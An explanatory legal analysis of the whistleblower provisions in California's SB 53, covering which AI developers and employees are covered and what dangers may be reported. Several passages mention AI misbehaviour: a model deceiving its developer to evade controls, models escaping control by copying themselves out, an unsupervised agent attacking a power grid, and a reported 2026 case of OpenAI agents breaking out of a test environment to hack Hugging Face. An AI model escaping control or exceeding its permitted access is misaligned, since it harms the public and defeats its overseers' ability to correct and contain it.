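# Whistleblower Protection for Catastrophic AI Risk under California's SB 53

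## Why California wrote a separate law for AI whistleblowers

SB 53 is a California law that regulates the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. These companies must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also protects certain employees from punishment when they report a danger or a breach of these duties. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote the bill, began with whistleblower protection in early 2025 and added most of the duties on companies that summer.

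California already had a whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry, including AI. But it doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer at an AI company runs tests which suggest that a new model could coach an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Her managers release it anyway, skipping a review that the company's own safety policy calls for. No statute or regulation requires the review or forbids the release. If the engineer reports this to the state Attorney General and the company fires her, she has no claim under section 1102.5. The real position in early 2025 was not far from this, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described a "regulatory vacuum" in the industry.

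### What Section 1102.5 protects

The section forbids employers from adopting or enforcing any policy that stops employees from disclosing certain information, and from retaliating against employees who disclose it. It covers disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, as well as testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. It applies whether or not reporting problems is part of the employee's job.

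Protection is limited to reports of suspected breaches of law. In the wording reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), the employee must have reasonable cause to think that the report reveals a breach of a state or federal statute, or of "a local, state, or federal rule or regulation". An employee who mistakenly reports a breach can still be protected if the belief was reasonable.

Within that limit, the statute is broad. Rosa Lee Cardenas, a dental hygienist, told the police that a coworker may have stolen her wedding ring at the office, and her employer fired her. The law firm Proskauer reports that in *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc.* (2015), a jury awarded her about $118,000 and the Court of Appeal affirmed the judgment. Because theft is a crime, reporting her suspicion was enough to protect her. Reporting a well-founded fear that a model could help somebody start an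 epidemic would not have protected an employee unless they could also reasonably think that the company had broken some law.

A broken company safety policy does not fill the gap. The statute refers to "local, state, or federal" rules, and a policy that a company wrote for itself, and may rewrite, does not come from a government. Breaking it can still matter indirectly. If a company had described its safety policy to investors in terms that amounted to fraud, an employee could report the fraud, and the broken policy would be part of the evidence. The protection would then come from the fraud statute.

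Many other whistleblower laws protect more than reports of lawbreaking. California's separate act for state employees also covers reports of a "threat to public health", as the Supreme Court of California noted in *Miklosy v. Regents of the University of California* in 2008. Before SB 53, a clerk at a state agency was therefore protected when warning of a lawful danger, but an engineer at a private AI company was not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from early 2026, contrasts California with New York, whose general law does protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Wiener has called SB 53's protection for reports of lawful dangers "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* correctly responds that federal laws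 on aviation, cars and railways have protected such reports for years, as has California's own law on health care. SB 53 extended a familiar kind of protection to an industry that lacked it.

### Exit agreements, a veto and an expert report

The gap in Section 1102.5 mattered more because of the agreements AI companies had their staff sign. In February 2024 William Saunders resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to keep far more capable AI systems under human control. That September he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or tell anyone they had signed. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he said of employees who refused, "You would lose all the equity you had in the company." *A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Saunders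 and twelve others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published in June 2024, urged companies to give up practices that discourage whistleblowing. The signatories thought the risks could extend to human extinction.

Saunders described one company, but the three groups that sponsored SB 53 (Encode, a youth-led AI policy organisation, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) made a wider claim to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025. They wrote that AI companies in general use non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements "often limiting nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law". They named no contract, so the claim is hard to check, but it explains why the boundary of Section 1102.5 mattered. Under such a contract, an employee can disclose little beyond what a statute protects. The sponsors also said AI was a special case because it had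 almost no regulations. In an established industry, a safety hazard usually breaks some regulation, so an employee who reports it is protected.

Wiener's first attempt to change this was SB 1047, in 2024, and whistleblower protection was a small part of it. The bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and answer to a new state board. The whistleblower terms were broad. Employees could have reported noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. According to a comparison by the Public Press, the bill also covered contractors, advisers and board members, and reports about any risk of serious harm.

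Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, quotes his veto message at length. He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous, and that the public could get "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. None of the quoted passages concerns whistleblowers.

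After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of academics and policy experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It found that existing whistleblower protections in many sectors centre on violations of law, yet a company could do something plainly risky without breaking any, which is the problem facing the engineer in the example. The group's own example was "releasing a model without following the protocol laid out in a company's safety policy". It said only that lawmakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps with a good-faith test like those in cybersecurity. The Public Press reports that the group favoured covering contractors and third parties as well as all employees.

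In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a response to the draft version, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) had already worried that readers would take the example as a condition, so that an employee could report a lawful danger only if the company had also broken its own policy. Such a law would reward companies for having weak policies, since a company that made no commitments could not violate them. They recommended the federal approach, which depends on how serious and how likely the danger is. Federal employees, for instance, are protected when they reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also observed that a new law limited to reports of lawbreaking would probably be redundant, because Section 1102.5 already applied to AI companies.

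The final report kept the example about company policy. SB 53 as enacted follows the federal approach nearly word for word but adds a condition about catastrophic risk.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

In spring 2025, SB 53 was a short bill covering whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely letters against it. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the expert report, Senator Scott Wiener announced a larger version in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*. It would require the biggest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state, and would protect "employees and contractors" who revealed critical risks or violations.

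The July text of SB 53 also covered outside firms that a developer hires to assess catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The text barred developers from using a contract or policy to stop such a firm, or its staff, from going to the authorities. These firms got less protection than employees, because the clause covering them did not mention retaliation. If an auditor reported a developer, the developer could apparently have stopped hiring that auditor without violating the bill.

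Another round of amendments between 2 and 5 September, a few days before the session ended, cut the bill back. The table shows the whistleblower terms in each of the three versions.

| | Spring 2025 draft | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Any employee, plus a ban on gagging outside risk assessors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
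| What danger counts | A "critical risk": more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "catastrophic risk" with the same numbers, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
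| What breach counts | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any breach of the bill's transparency duties | Any breach of the act's transparency duties |

Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 widened the protection, but the other September changes to the whistleblower terms narrowed it.

Committee staff wrote in the September analysis that the amendments were made "to address opposition concerns". The changes they listed went well beyond whistleblowers. The amendments dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those involving actual harm. Companies would no longer publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and would instead give the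 state confidential summaries.

The list has only one entry on whistleblowers, the removal of contractors. Staff noted that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection under the new terms. The list omits the other big change, which narrowed coverage from any employee to the group in the last column of the table. The exact size of that group is disputed, but the Public Press counts thousands of junior and mid-level staff among those excluded. Assembly members could easily have missed the second change. The floor analysis they had for the final vote, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), repeats the list and summarises the whistleblower provision in the spring draft's terms, "employee" and "critical risk". The right wording was in the committee's longer analysis, which the floor analysis refers to.

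The public record only partly shows who asked for the narrowing and why. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener said he had worked with stakeholders "including the administration" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode called the last round of amendments "the result of negotiations both with the Governor's admin and stakeholders". When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the reasons soon after the bill passed, he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson later declined to name those involved.

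Billen's colleague Sunny Gandhi gave the fullest explanation. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi had some sympathy with them, arguing that if too many people had the protection, more of them would use it unfairly. The worry is reasonable for whistleblowing in general but fits this bill poorly. The July draft protected reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not to newspapers. The enacted version also exempts employee reports from California's public records law.

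In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that SB 53 "unnecessarily re-writes California Whistleblower law for just one industry". They argued that whistleblower laws are deliberately tied to illegal acts so that everyone knows what counts, and that current law already covers AI. Current law does cover AI companies that break the law, but it does not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. One of the letter's examples also weakens its argument. The groups credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, with protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That phrase comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees and which Bullock and Arnold had cited as a model for protecting reports of more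 than illegal acts.

Their second objection is stronger. Experts disagree about what is risky in research, and a test such as "specific and substantial danger" leaves room for argument over what meets it. Critics on the other side made much the same complaint. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report safely. The September amendments kept the uncertain test and reduced the number of people who could rely on it.

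Despite opposition from others in the industry, Anthropic, a leading developer, supported the final bill and listed "clear whistleblower protections" among its merits. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### The shape of the law

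As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its main rules in two chapters of different codes. The Transparency chapter, sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, sets out developers' duties to publish and report. The Whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, protects employees.

The Whistleblower chapter protects two kinds of report by "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. A danger report discloses that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. A violation report discloses that the developer has broken the Transparency chapter. For both, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, the same standard as in Section 1102.5. Other employees still have the protection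 of Section 1102.5, which the Whistleblower chapter expressly preserves. That section now covers more, because the Transparency chapter is a state statute and any employee may report a breach of it. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the act's major success because it greatly increased the number of safety problems that employees can report as violations of law.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

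The engineer's options depend largely on her employer's tier. At a frontier developer below the revenue line, skipping the review still violates only company policy, so she would have to report a danger, which only a covered employee can do. At a large frontier developer whose published framework promises the review, skipping it violates state law, and she can report the violation whatever her job is.

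## Which companies and which workers are covered

An employee's position under SB 53 depends on two numerical tests applied to her employer and one rather vague sentence applied to her job. The law doesn't list companies or job titles. Most of the argument is about the sentence, but commentators have had trouble with the numerical tests too.

### The compute test

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act defines foundation models as those that learn from broad data and can do a wide range of tasks, so an enormous model built only to forecast the weather would not count. The computing total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts how a model behaves), so a model can cross the threshold after its first run.

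A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model for which it "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations of computing power. It apparently remains one even if every model it builds afterwards is small, because the definition includes any company that has trained a frontier model. A startup that adapts another company's frontier model usually isn't a frontier developer. The total computing power behind its product may exceed 10^26 operations, but the definition depends on how much the startup itself used, which is usually a tiny share.

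Once a company is covered, the Whistleblower chapter also protects danger reports about its smaller models. The Transparency chapter regulates only frontier models, but the Whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models. An employer might call this a drafting accident, since California Assembly committee staff listed the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the September 2025 amendments. The employee has the better argument, because the chapter uses the broader term throughout, including in its title, and courts must read the act liberally.

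In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models over the law's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major labs to cross it soon. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI still counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large frontier developer.

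That list was probably too short on the day it appeared. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) had reported in December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and wrote of "frontier AI developers like ourselves". Only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework, so Anthropic evidently considers itself one.

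The think tank Brookings estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article put the compute threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs and concluded that no model met it. If that were true, few or no companies would be covered, because revenue alone does not bring a company under the act. The companies named are still a sensible guess at who is covered today. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic clearly are, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft probably are.

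Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has used enough training compute to be a frontier developer, because the reports that developers must publish about their models don't have to include that figure. The Whistleblower chapter binds only frontier developers, and its "reasonable cause to believe" standard applies to the danger or violation that the employee reports. An employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that her employer's training runs are large enough would therefore probably lose a claim under the chapter. Section 1102.5, by contrast, binds every employer and protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute.

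The threshold also misses some risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Over time, the threshold may increasingly cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has warned that regulators who rely on training compute must either handle a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold.

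California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Any change is up to the Legislature. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen colleagues, treated the choice of which companies to cover as one California still had to make.

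An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq notes that the act isn't expressly limited to developers based in California and predicts that the state will apply it to companies that sell AI products there.

### The revenue test, and xAI as an example

The whistleblower protections and the duty to publish basic reports on new models apply to all frontier developers, regardless of revenue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). Developers above the revenue threshold must also meet the framework duties and give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

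The $500 million can come from any line of business, and affiliates' revenue counts too. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under the same control. The law firm Steptoe reads this as "potentially including major investors", which is right only for investors with control. A company that holds a large minority stake but cannot direct the developer is not an affiliate. The act does not define control, though, so some cases will be hard to decide.

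xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, is a good test of the rule. The Institute for Law & AI's January list had it as a frontier developer but not a large one. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for the rocket company's stock market listing, dates its acquisition of xAI to February 2026. A parent company is the plainest kind of affiliate. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), SpaceX had $18.67 billion in consolidated revenue in 2025, about 37 times the threshold.

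xAI could object that SpaceX did not own it in 2025. The definition fixes the year of the revenue but not the date on which the companies must be affiliates, so the objection isn't silly. It fails anyway if Elon Musk controlled both companies before the merger, because companies under common control are affiliates. Fortune (2026) reports that he holds 85% of the votes at SpaceX. He founded xAI, and if he controlled it too, SpaceX's revenue counted from the start.

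The classification looks doubtful even without SpaceX. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a holding company that already owned both xAI and the social network X, so X's revenue counted too. Axios puts the revenue of the unit containing X and xAI at $818 million for the first quarter of 2026 alone, so the two are unlikely to have taken in less than $500 million in all of 2025. xAI was probably a large frontier developer from the day the act took effect, and the January list seems to have overlooked the affiliate rule.

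MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX listed California's frontier AI act among the regulatory risks facing xAI, which is some evidence that the act covers xAI. SpaceX also calls Grok "our family of frontier models" in the filing, but that is not evidence of coverage, because the filing's glossary defines a frontier model as a leading-edge language model, with no mention of compute.

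Because xAI is in the higher tier, any of its staff can report a violation of state law if the company breaks a commitment in its framework. SpaceX's rocket engineers do not become employees of a frontier developer. An affiliate's revenue counts towards the threshold, but the duties apply only to the company that trains the models.

### Two definitions of a critical safety incident

The Whistleblower chapter defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Coverage therefore depends on the meaning of "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines twice. The definition in the Transparency chapter determines what a developer must report to OES, the state's emergency services office, while the separate definition in the Whistleblower chapter determines which employees are covered.

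| Event | Transparency chapter (frontier models) | Whistleblower chapter (any foundation model) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
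| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same conditions |

The first row matters most. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Suppose a thief copies a company's weights and uses them to drain bank accounts, but nobody is hurt. If the losses stay well below the catastrophic level, the company has no incident to report to OES. Under the Whistleblower chapter, the theft is still a critical safety incident, so the people whose job is to prevent it are covered employees.

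It is less clear whether copying weights is itself a "loss of property" before anyone misuses them. The Transparency chapter defines property to include intangible property, but the Whistleblower chapter, which uses several of the Transparency chapter's definitions, does not include that one. Both chapters exclude a fall in the value of equity, so a drop in the company's share price after a theft would not count.

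SB 53 covers employees responsible for the *risk* of incidents, which exists before any incident does, and they can report a danger that has not yet caused harm. Several commentators have misread the definition of an incident as a list of what employees may report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that concerns "should not need to result in these dramatic occurrences" before an employee can raise them. The San Francisco Public Press told readers that protection generally requires injury or death to have happened already. The report also need not concern the employee's own specialty. For example, an engineer who protects model weights could report that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens.

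In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under that threshold, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. But an OpenAI employee responsible for containing such agents would still have been a covered employee, because her status depends on the risk she works on, not on whether the escape qualified as an incident.

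### How many employees are covered

The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading of which workers are covered. Under the broad reading, a substantial share of a lab's staff qualifies, including anyone responsible for information security, because the list of incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights. Under the narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only those of its members who handle catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

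The wording gives the broad reading a good deal of support. "Assessing, managing, or addressing" are alternatives, so an employee needs to be responsible for only one of them. The definition says "responsible" without adding "primarily" or "directly", although Luskin's summary adds "directly". It also has no seniority test. It covers a junior analyst who tests models for dangerous behaviour but not a vice-president of sales, although the Public Press describes the law as excluding low- and mid-level staff.

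The broad reading can still go too far. The Institute's argument about information security extends from model weights to a company's sensitive data in general, but the definition mentions only weights, so an engineer who maintains the payroll system has a weak case. The legislative history also supports the narrow reading, because the September amendments replaced "any employee" with this group. That change would have achieved little if the definition covered everyone whose work is remotely related to safety.

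The most natural reading lies between the two and depends on assigned duties. It covers engineers who protect model weights, people who test models for dangerous abilities, researchers who monitor models for deception, and staff who respond to incidents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes the covered work similarly, as "risk assessment, safety management, or incident response". Managers who weigh those risks before approving a release should qualify as well. A pretraining researcher, who works on the first and largest stage of a model's training, usually would not, unless her duties include watching the run for signs that the model is evading control.

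An employee who is unsure whether she is covered can look for evidence in her company's documents. A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it governs that work internally. A job description that matches those passages would be strong evidence that she is covered. So would a notice of rights addressed to her, because SB 53 requires developers to give one to covered employees. A poster for all employees is weaker evidence. Not receiving a personal notice doesn't show that she isn't covered, since a developer cannot change her status by failing to notify her.

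Timing may also leave a gap in protection. The law protects a covered employee who discloses something, which suggests that she must hold the safety role when she makes the report. A researcher who reports what she saw only after moving from the safety team to a product team may have lost protection for a danger report.

### What everyone else keeps

Section 1107.1(j), the clause that preserves Section 1102.5, specifically mentions the right of employees who aren't covered to report violations of either chapter. A communications manager who learns that her company has made materially false statements about catastrophic risk is protected if she reports this to the Attorney General. She can also report that the company fired a safety researcher for whistleblowing, because the firing would violate the Whistleblower chapter.

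If she reports a danger, she has no more protection than the engineer had before SB 53. The line also produces odd results within a company. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with other duties under the Transparency chapter, such as writing the public report on a new model, isn't clearly a covered employee. That person can report a violation under Section 1102.5 but cannot rely on the Whistleblower chapter's protections.

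A lawsuit against xAI shows what a worker has to allege when only the older protection applies. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Devin Kim, an early engineer at the company, sued in June 2026. Kim says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. SB 53 was not yet in force. His complaint ties his warnings to lawbreaking, as Section 1102.5 requires, by alleging that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". If the events had happened a year later, his work on guardrails for Grok would have given him a good claim to be a covered employee under SB 53, and he could have relied on the danger alone, without alleging lawbreaking.

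### Contractors, evaluators, directors and staff abroad

Both laws protect employees, not contractors. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that frontier companies often rely on them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. So some of the people whose job is to assess the risk of an incident have no protection under either law when they report one.

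A contractor's best chance of protection is to show that she is legally an employee. Section 2775 of the Labor Code presumes that she is, unless the company proves that she works free of its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade of her own. Testing models is close to the core of an AI developer's business, so a full-time red-teamer would have a real argument, although the code contains many exemptions. The Institute for Law & AI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might be able to make this argument. Greenberg Traurig advised developers to make sure their contractors and service providers follow the law too, citing California's "expansive definitions" of an employee and its joint-employer rules, under which a worker can have two employers at once. Litigating these questions would be hard for someone who has just lost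 her income.

Outside evaluators usually work for a separate firm. Section 1102.5 forbids that firm to punish its staff for reporting that a developer has broken the Transparency chapter, since the section isn't limited to violations by the employer. It does not stop the developer from dropping the firm. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not protect those third parties if they speak up. Contractors and evaluators can still report a critical safety incident to OES, which must accept reports from the public, but OES may choose not to review them and the person reporting gets no protection.

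Board members are not employees unless they also hold a job at the company. Their omission is strange at large frontier developers, which must share anonymous staff reports with directors at least every quarter. A director could learn of a serious danger from these reports and have no protection for taking it to the Attorney General.

An employee's protection can depend as much on where she works as on her job. The Institute for Law & AI reads the Labor Code as governing only employees whose contracts are under California law. On that reading, a researcher in London on an English contract would have to rely on British law, even if her employer is in San Francisco and her colleagues there test the same models. If her contract did choose California law, a court might still ask whether the Legislature meant to protect work done in another country. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower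 law covers dangers even when no law is broken, so a communications manager in a company's New York office may have a right that her counterpart in San Francisco lacks.

### The case for a small group

The Institute for Law & AI regards the limit as a weakness overall, but its commentary gives a better argument for it than Sunny Gandhi's worries about misuse and trade secrets. Judging whether a model poses a catastrophic danger takes expertise, and the people responsible for the risk are best placed to do it, so restricting danger reports to them should produce fewer but better reports.

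The trade-secrets argument is weak because the act protects safety and security staff, who are among the people who know the most sensitive facts about a model. The expertise argument is sound for communications managers but fails for contract red-teamers. They may know more about a model's dangers than most employees, but the act excludes them because of how the company pays them.

Critics would drop the limit altogether. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group, told the Public Press that the broadest possible scope always best protects both whistleblowers and the people a danger affects. Luskin prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Charles Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, which would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. According to the Public Press, the federal laws on aviation, cars and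 railways cover any employee or contractor. Those laws haven't made safety reporting unworkable in their industries, and the expertise argument is no stronger for AI than for aircraft. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard already excludes baseless reports, whoever makes them.

### Five workers compared

The table shows which reports the two laws protect at a large frontier developer in California, assuming each worker meets the reasonable cause standard.

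| Worker | Covered employee? | Danger report | Violation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer who protects model weights | Very likely, because theft of weights that causes property loss is an incident | Protected if covered | Protected under the Whistleblower chapter if covered, and under Section 1102.5 in any case |
| Pretraining researcher | Probably not, unless her duties include watching for loss of control or deception | Not protected unless covered | Protected under Section 1102.5 |
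| Red-team contractor | No, unless a court finds that she is legally an employee | Not protected; protected if a court finds that she is an employee | Not protected; protected if a court finds that she is an employee |
| Communications manager | No | Not protected | Protected under Section 1102.5 |
| London-based safety researcher | Only if California employment law governs her job | Protected only if California law applies | Protected only if California law applies |

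## Reporting a danger when no law has been broken

If the company that skipped its own safety review is a frontier developer below the revenue threshold, the engineer who works there can rely only on a danger report.

To be protected under section 1107.1(a)(1) of the Labor Code, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer can try to defeat her claim by disputing any part of this test.

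### Activities

The act does not define "activities", but its definition of catastrophic risk largely shows which ones count. That definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a foundation model, and only deployment involves customers. A developer can therefore pose a reportable danger by training a model that learns to evade its controls, keeping the weights on a poorly secured server, or giving an internal agent too much access to the developer's systems.

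An insider's report matters most for unreleased models, which nobody outside the company has seen. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they deploy it. Large developers send OES confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but smaller frontier developers don't have to tell the state anything about an unreleased model unless a critical safety incident occurs.

The danger must come from the developer's activities, but someone else can cause the harm. If a customer uses a released model to make a weapon, the developer's deployment of the model has contributed to the harm.

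### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature set the threshold of harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damaged or lost. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's conduct must contribute materially to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. All the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things.

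| What the model does | Example that counts | Example that probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Coaching an amateur through making a pathogen | Coaching the same amateur through making a conventional bomb |
| Without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | An agent left to itself breaks into a power grid and shuts it down | Criminals use the model to attack the grid and check each step |
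| Evades the control of its developer or user | A model copies itself to outside servers and keeps running there | A model under full control makes a fatal mistake |

The bomb example comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which criticised an early draft of SB 53 for leaving it out. The enacted text still leaves it out. Ordinary error is another gap. Suppose a hospital chain lets a model set drug doses, and a faulty update poisons 80 patients overnight. The number of victims is well over the threshold, but the risk probably falls outside the definition, because such an honest mistake would not be murder or assault if a person made it, the model has attacked no computer, and nobody has lost control of it.

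The "single incident" requirement excludes more dangers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times, which might not qualify. An epidemic should qualify, even if it kills people for a year, because the deaths arise from one release of the pathogen.

Three kinds of risk do not count, whatever their size.

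- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. The engineer should therefore compare her model's answers with textbooks and search engines, not with a rival chatbot. Help that responds to the user's own work, such as working out why an experiment failed, is harder to match with a public source.
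- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** The San Francisco Public Press warns that an employee would have no protection for raising safety concerns if a federal agency accidentally killed people with an AI system that was out of control. That is plausible when the agency's own lawful use creates the risk. It is much less plausible when the model has a flaw that would let it escape any customer's control, because that risk begins with the developer.
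- **Other software.** Harm caused by a model in combination with other software does not count if the model did not contribute materially to it.

A fall in the value of equity does not count towards the $1 billion either. This rule affects how large a harm is and does not concern a dismissed employee's own shares. It qualifies the phrase "damage to or loss of property", which appears in the Whistleblower chapter only in the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The Public Press mistakenly took the rule to limit what a whistleblower can sue to recover.

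### The harm need not have happened

The Public Press wrongly claims that SB 53 protects a report only if harm has already happened. It makes an exception for employees who predict a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI, but its table comparing SB 53 with other laws lists SB 53 as "Not protected" in the column for reports made before harm occurs.

An employee may report a danger before any harm occurs. Section 1107.1(a) sets out what an employee may disclose, and its clause on danger reports refers to activities that "pose" a danger and to a foreseeable risk. The section does not use the term "critical safety incident," so the definition of that term does not limit what employees may report. If the Legislature had required harm first, an engineer who believed a model could help cause an epidemic would have to wait for the epidemic before warning anybody.

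Ganz and Koch also write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that covered employees can report "the very existence of a catastrophic risk". When the Public Press asked Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected people who spoke up before harm occurred, he said, "I think it would be before or after." He was right about reports made before harm, but protection afterward is less certain, because a company that has withdrawn a model for good may no longer "pose" any danger. An employee who reports after the harm would usually do better to say that the company failed to report the incident to OES, which violates the law.

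The Institute for Law & AI claims more narrowly that SB 53 does not protect employees who warn of the *risk* of a critical safety incident. This is true only for incidents too small to be catastrophic, such as a theft of weights that might lead to one death.

### "Specific and substantial"

No California court is known to have interpreted "specific and substantial danger" in the eleven months SB 53 has been in force. The closest guide is the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, because SB 53 follows its test for reports by government employees almost word for word.

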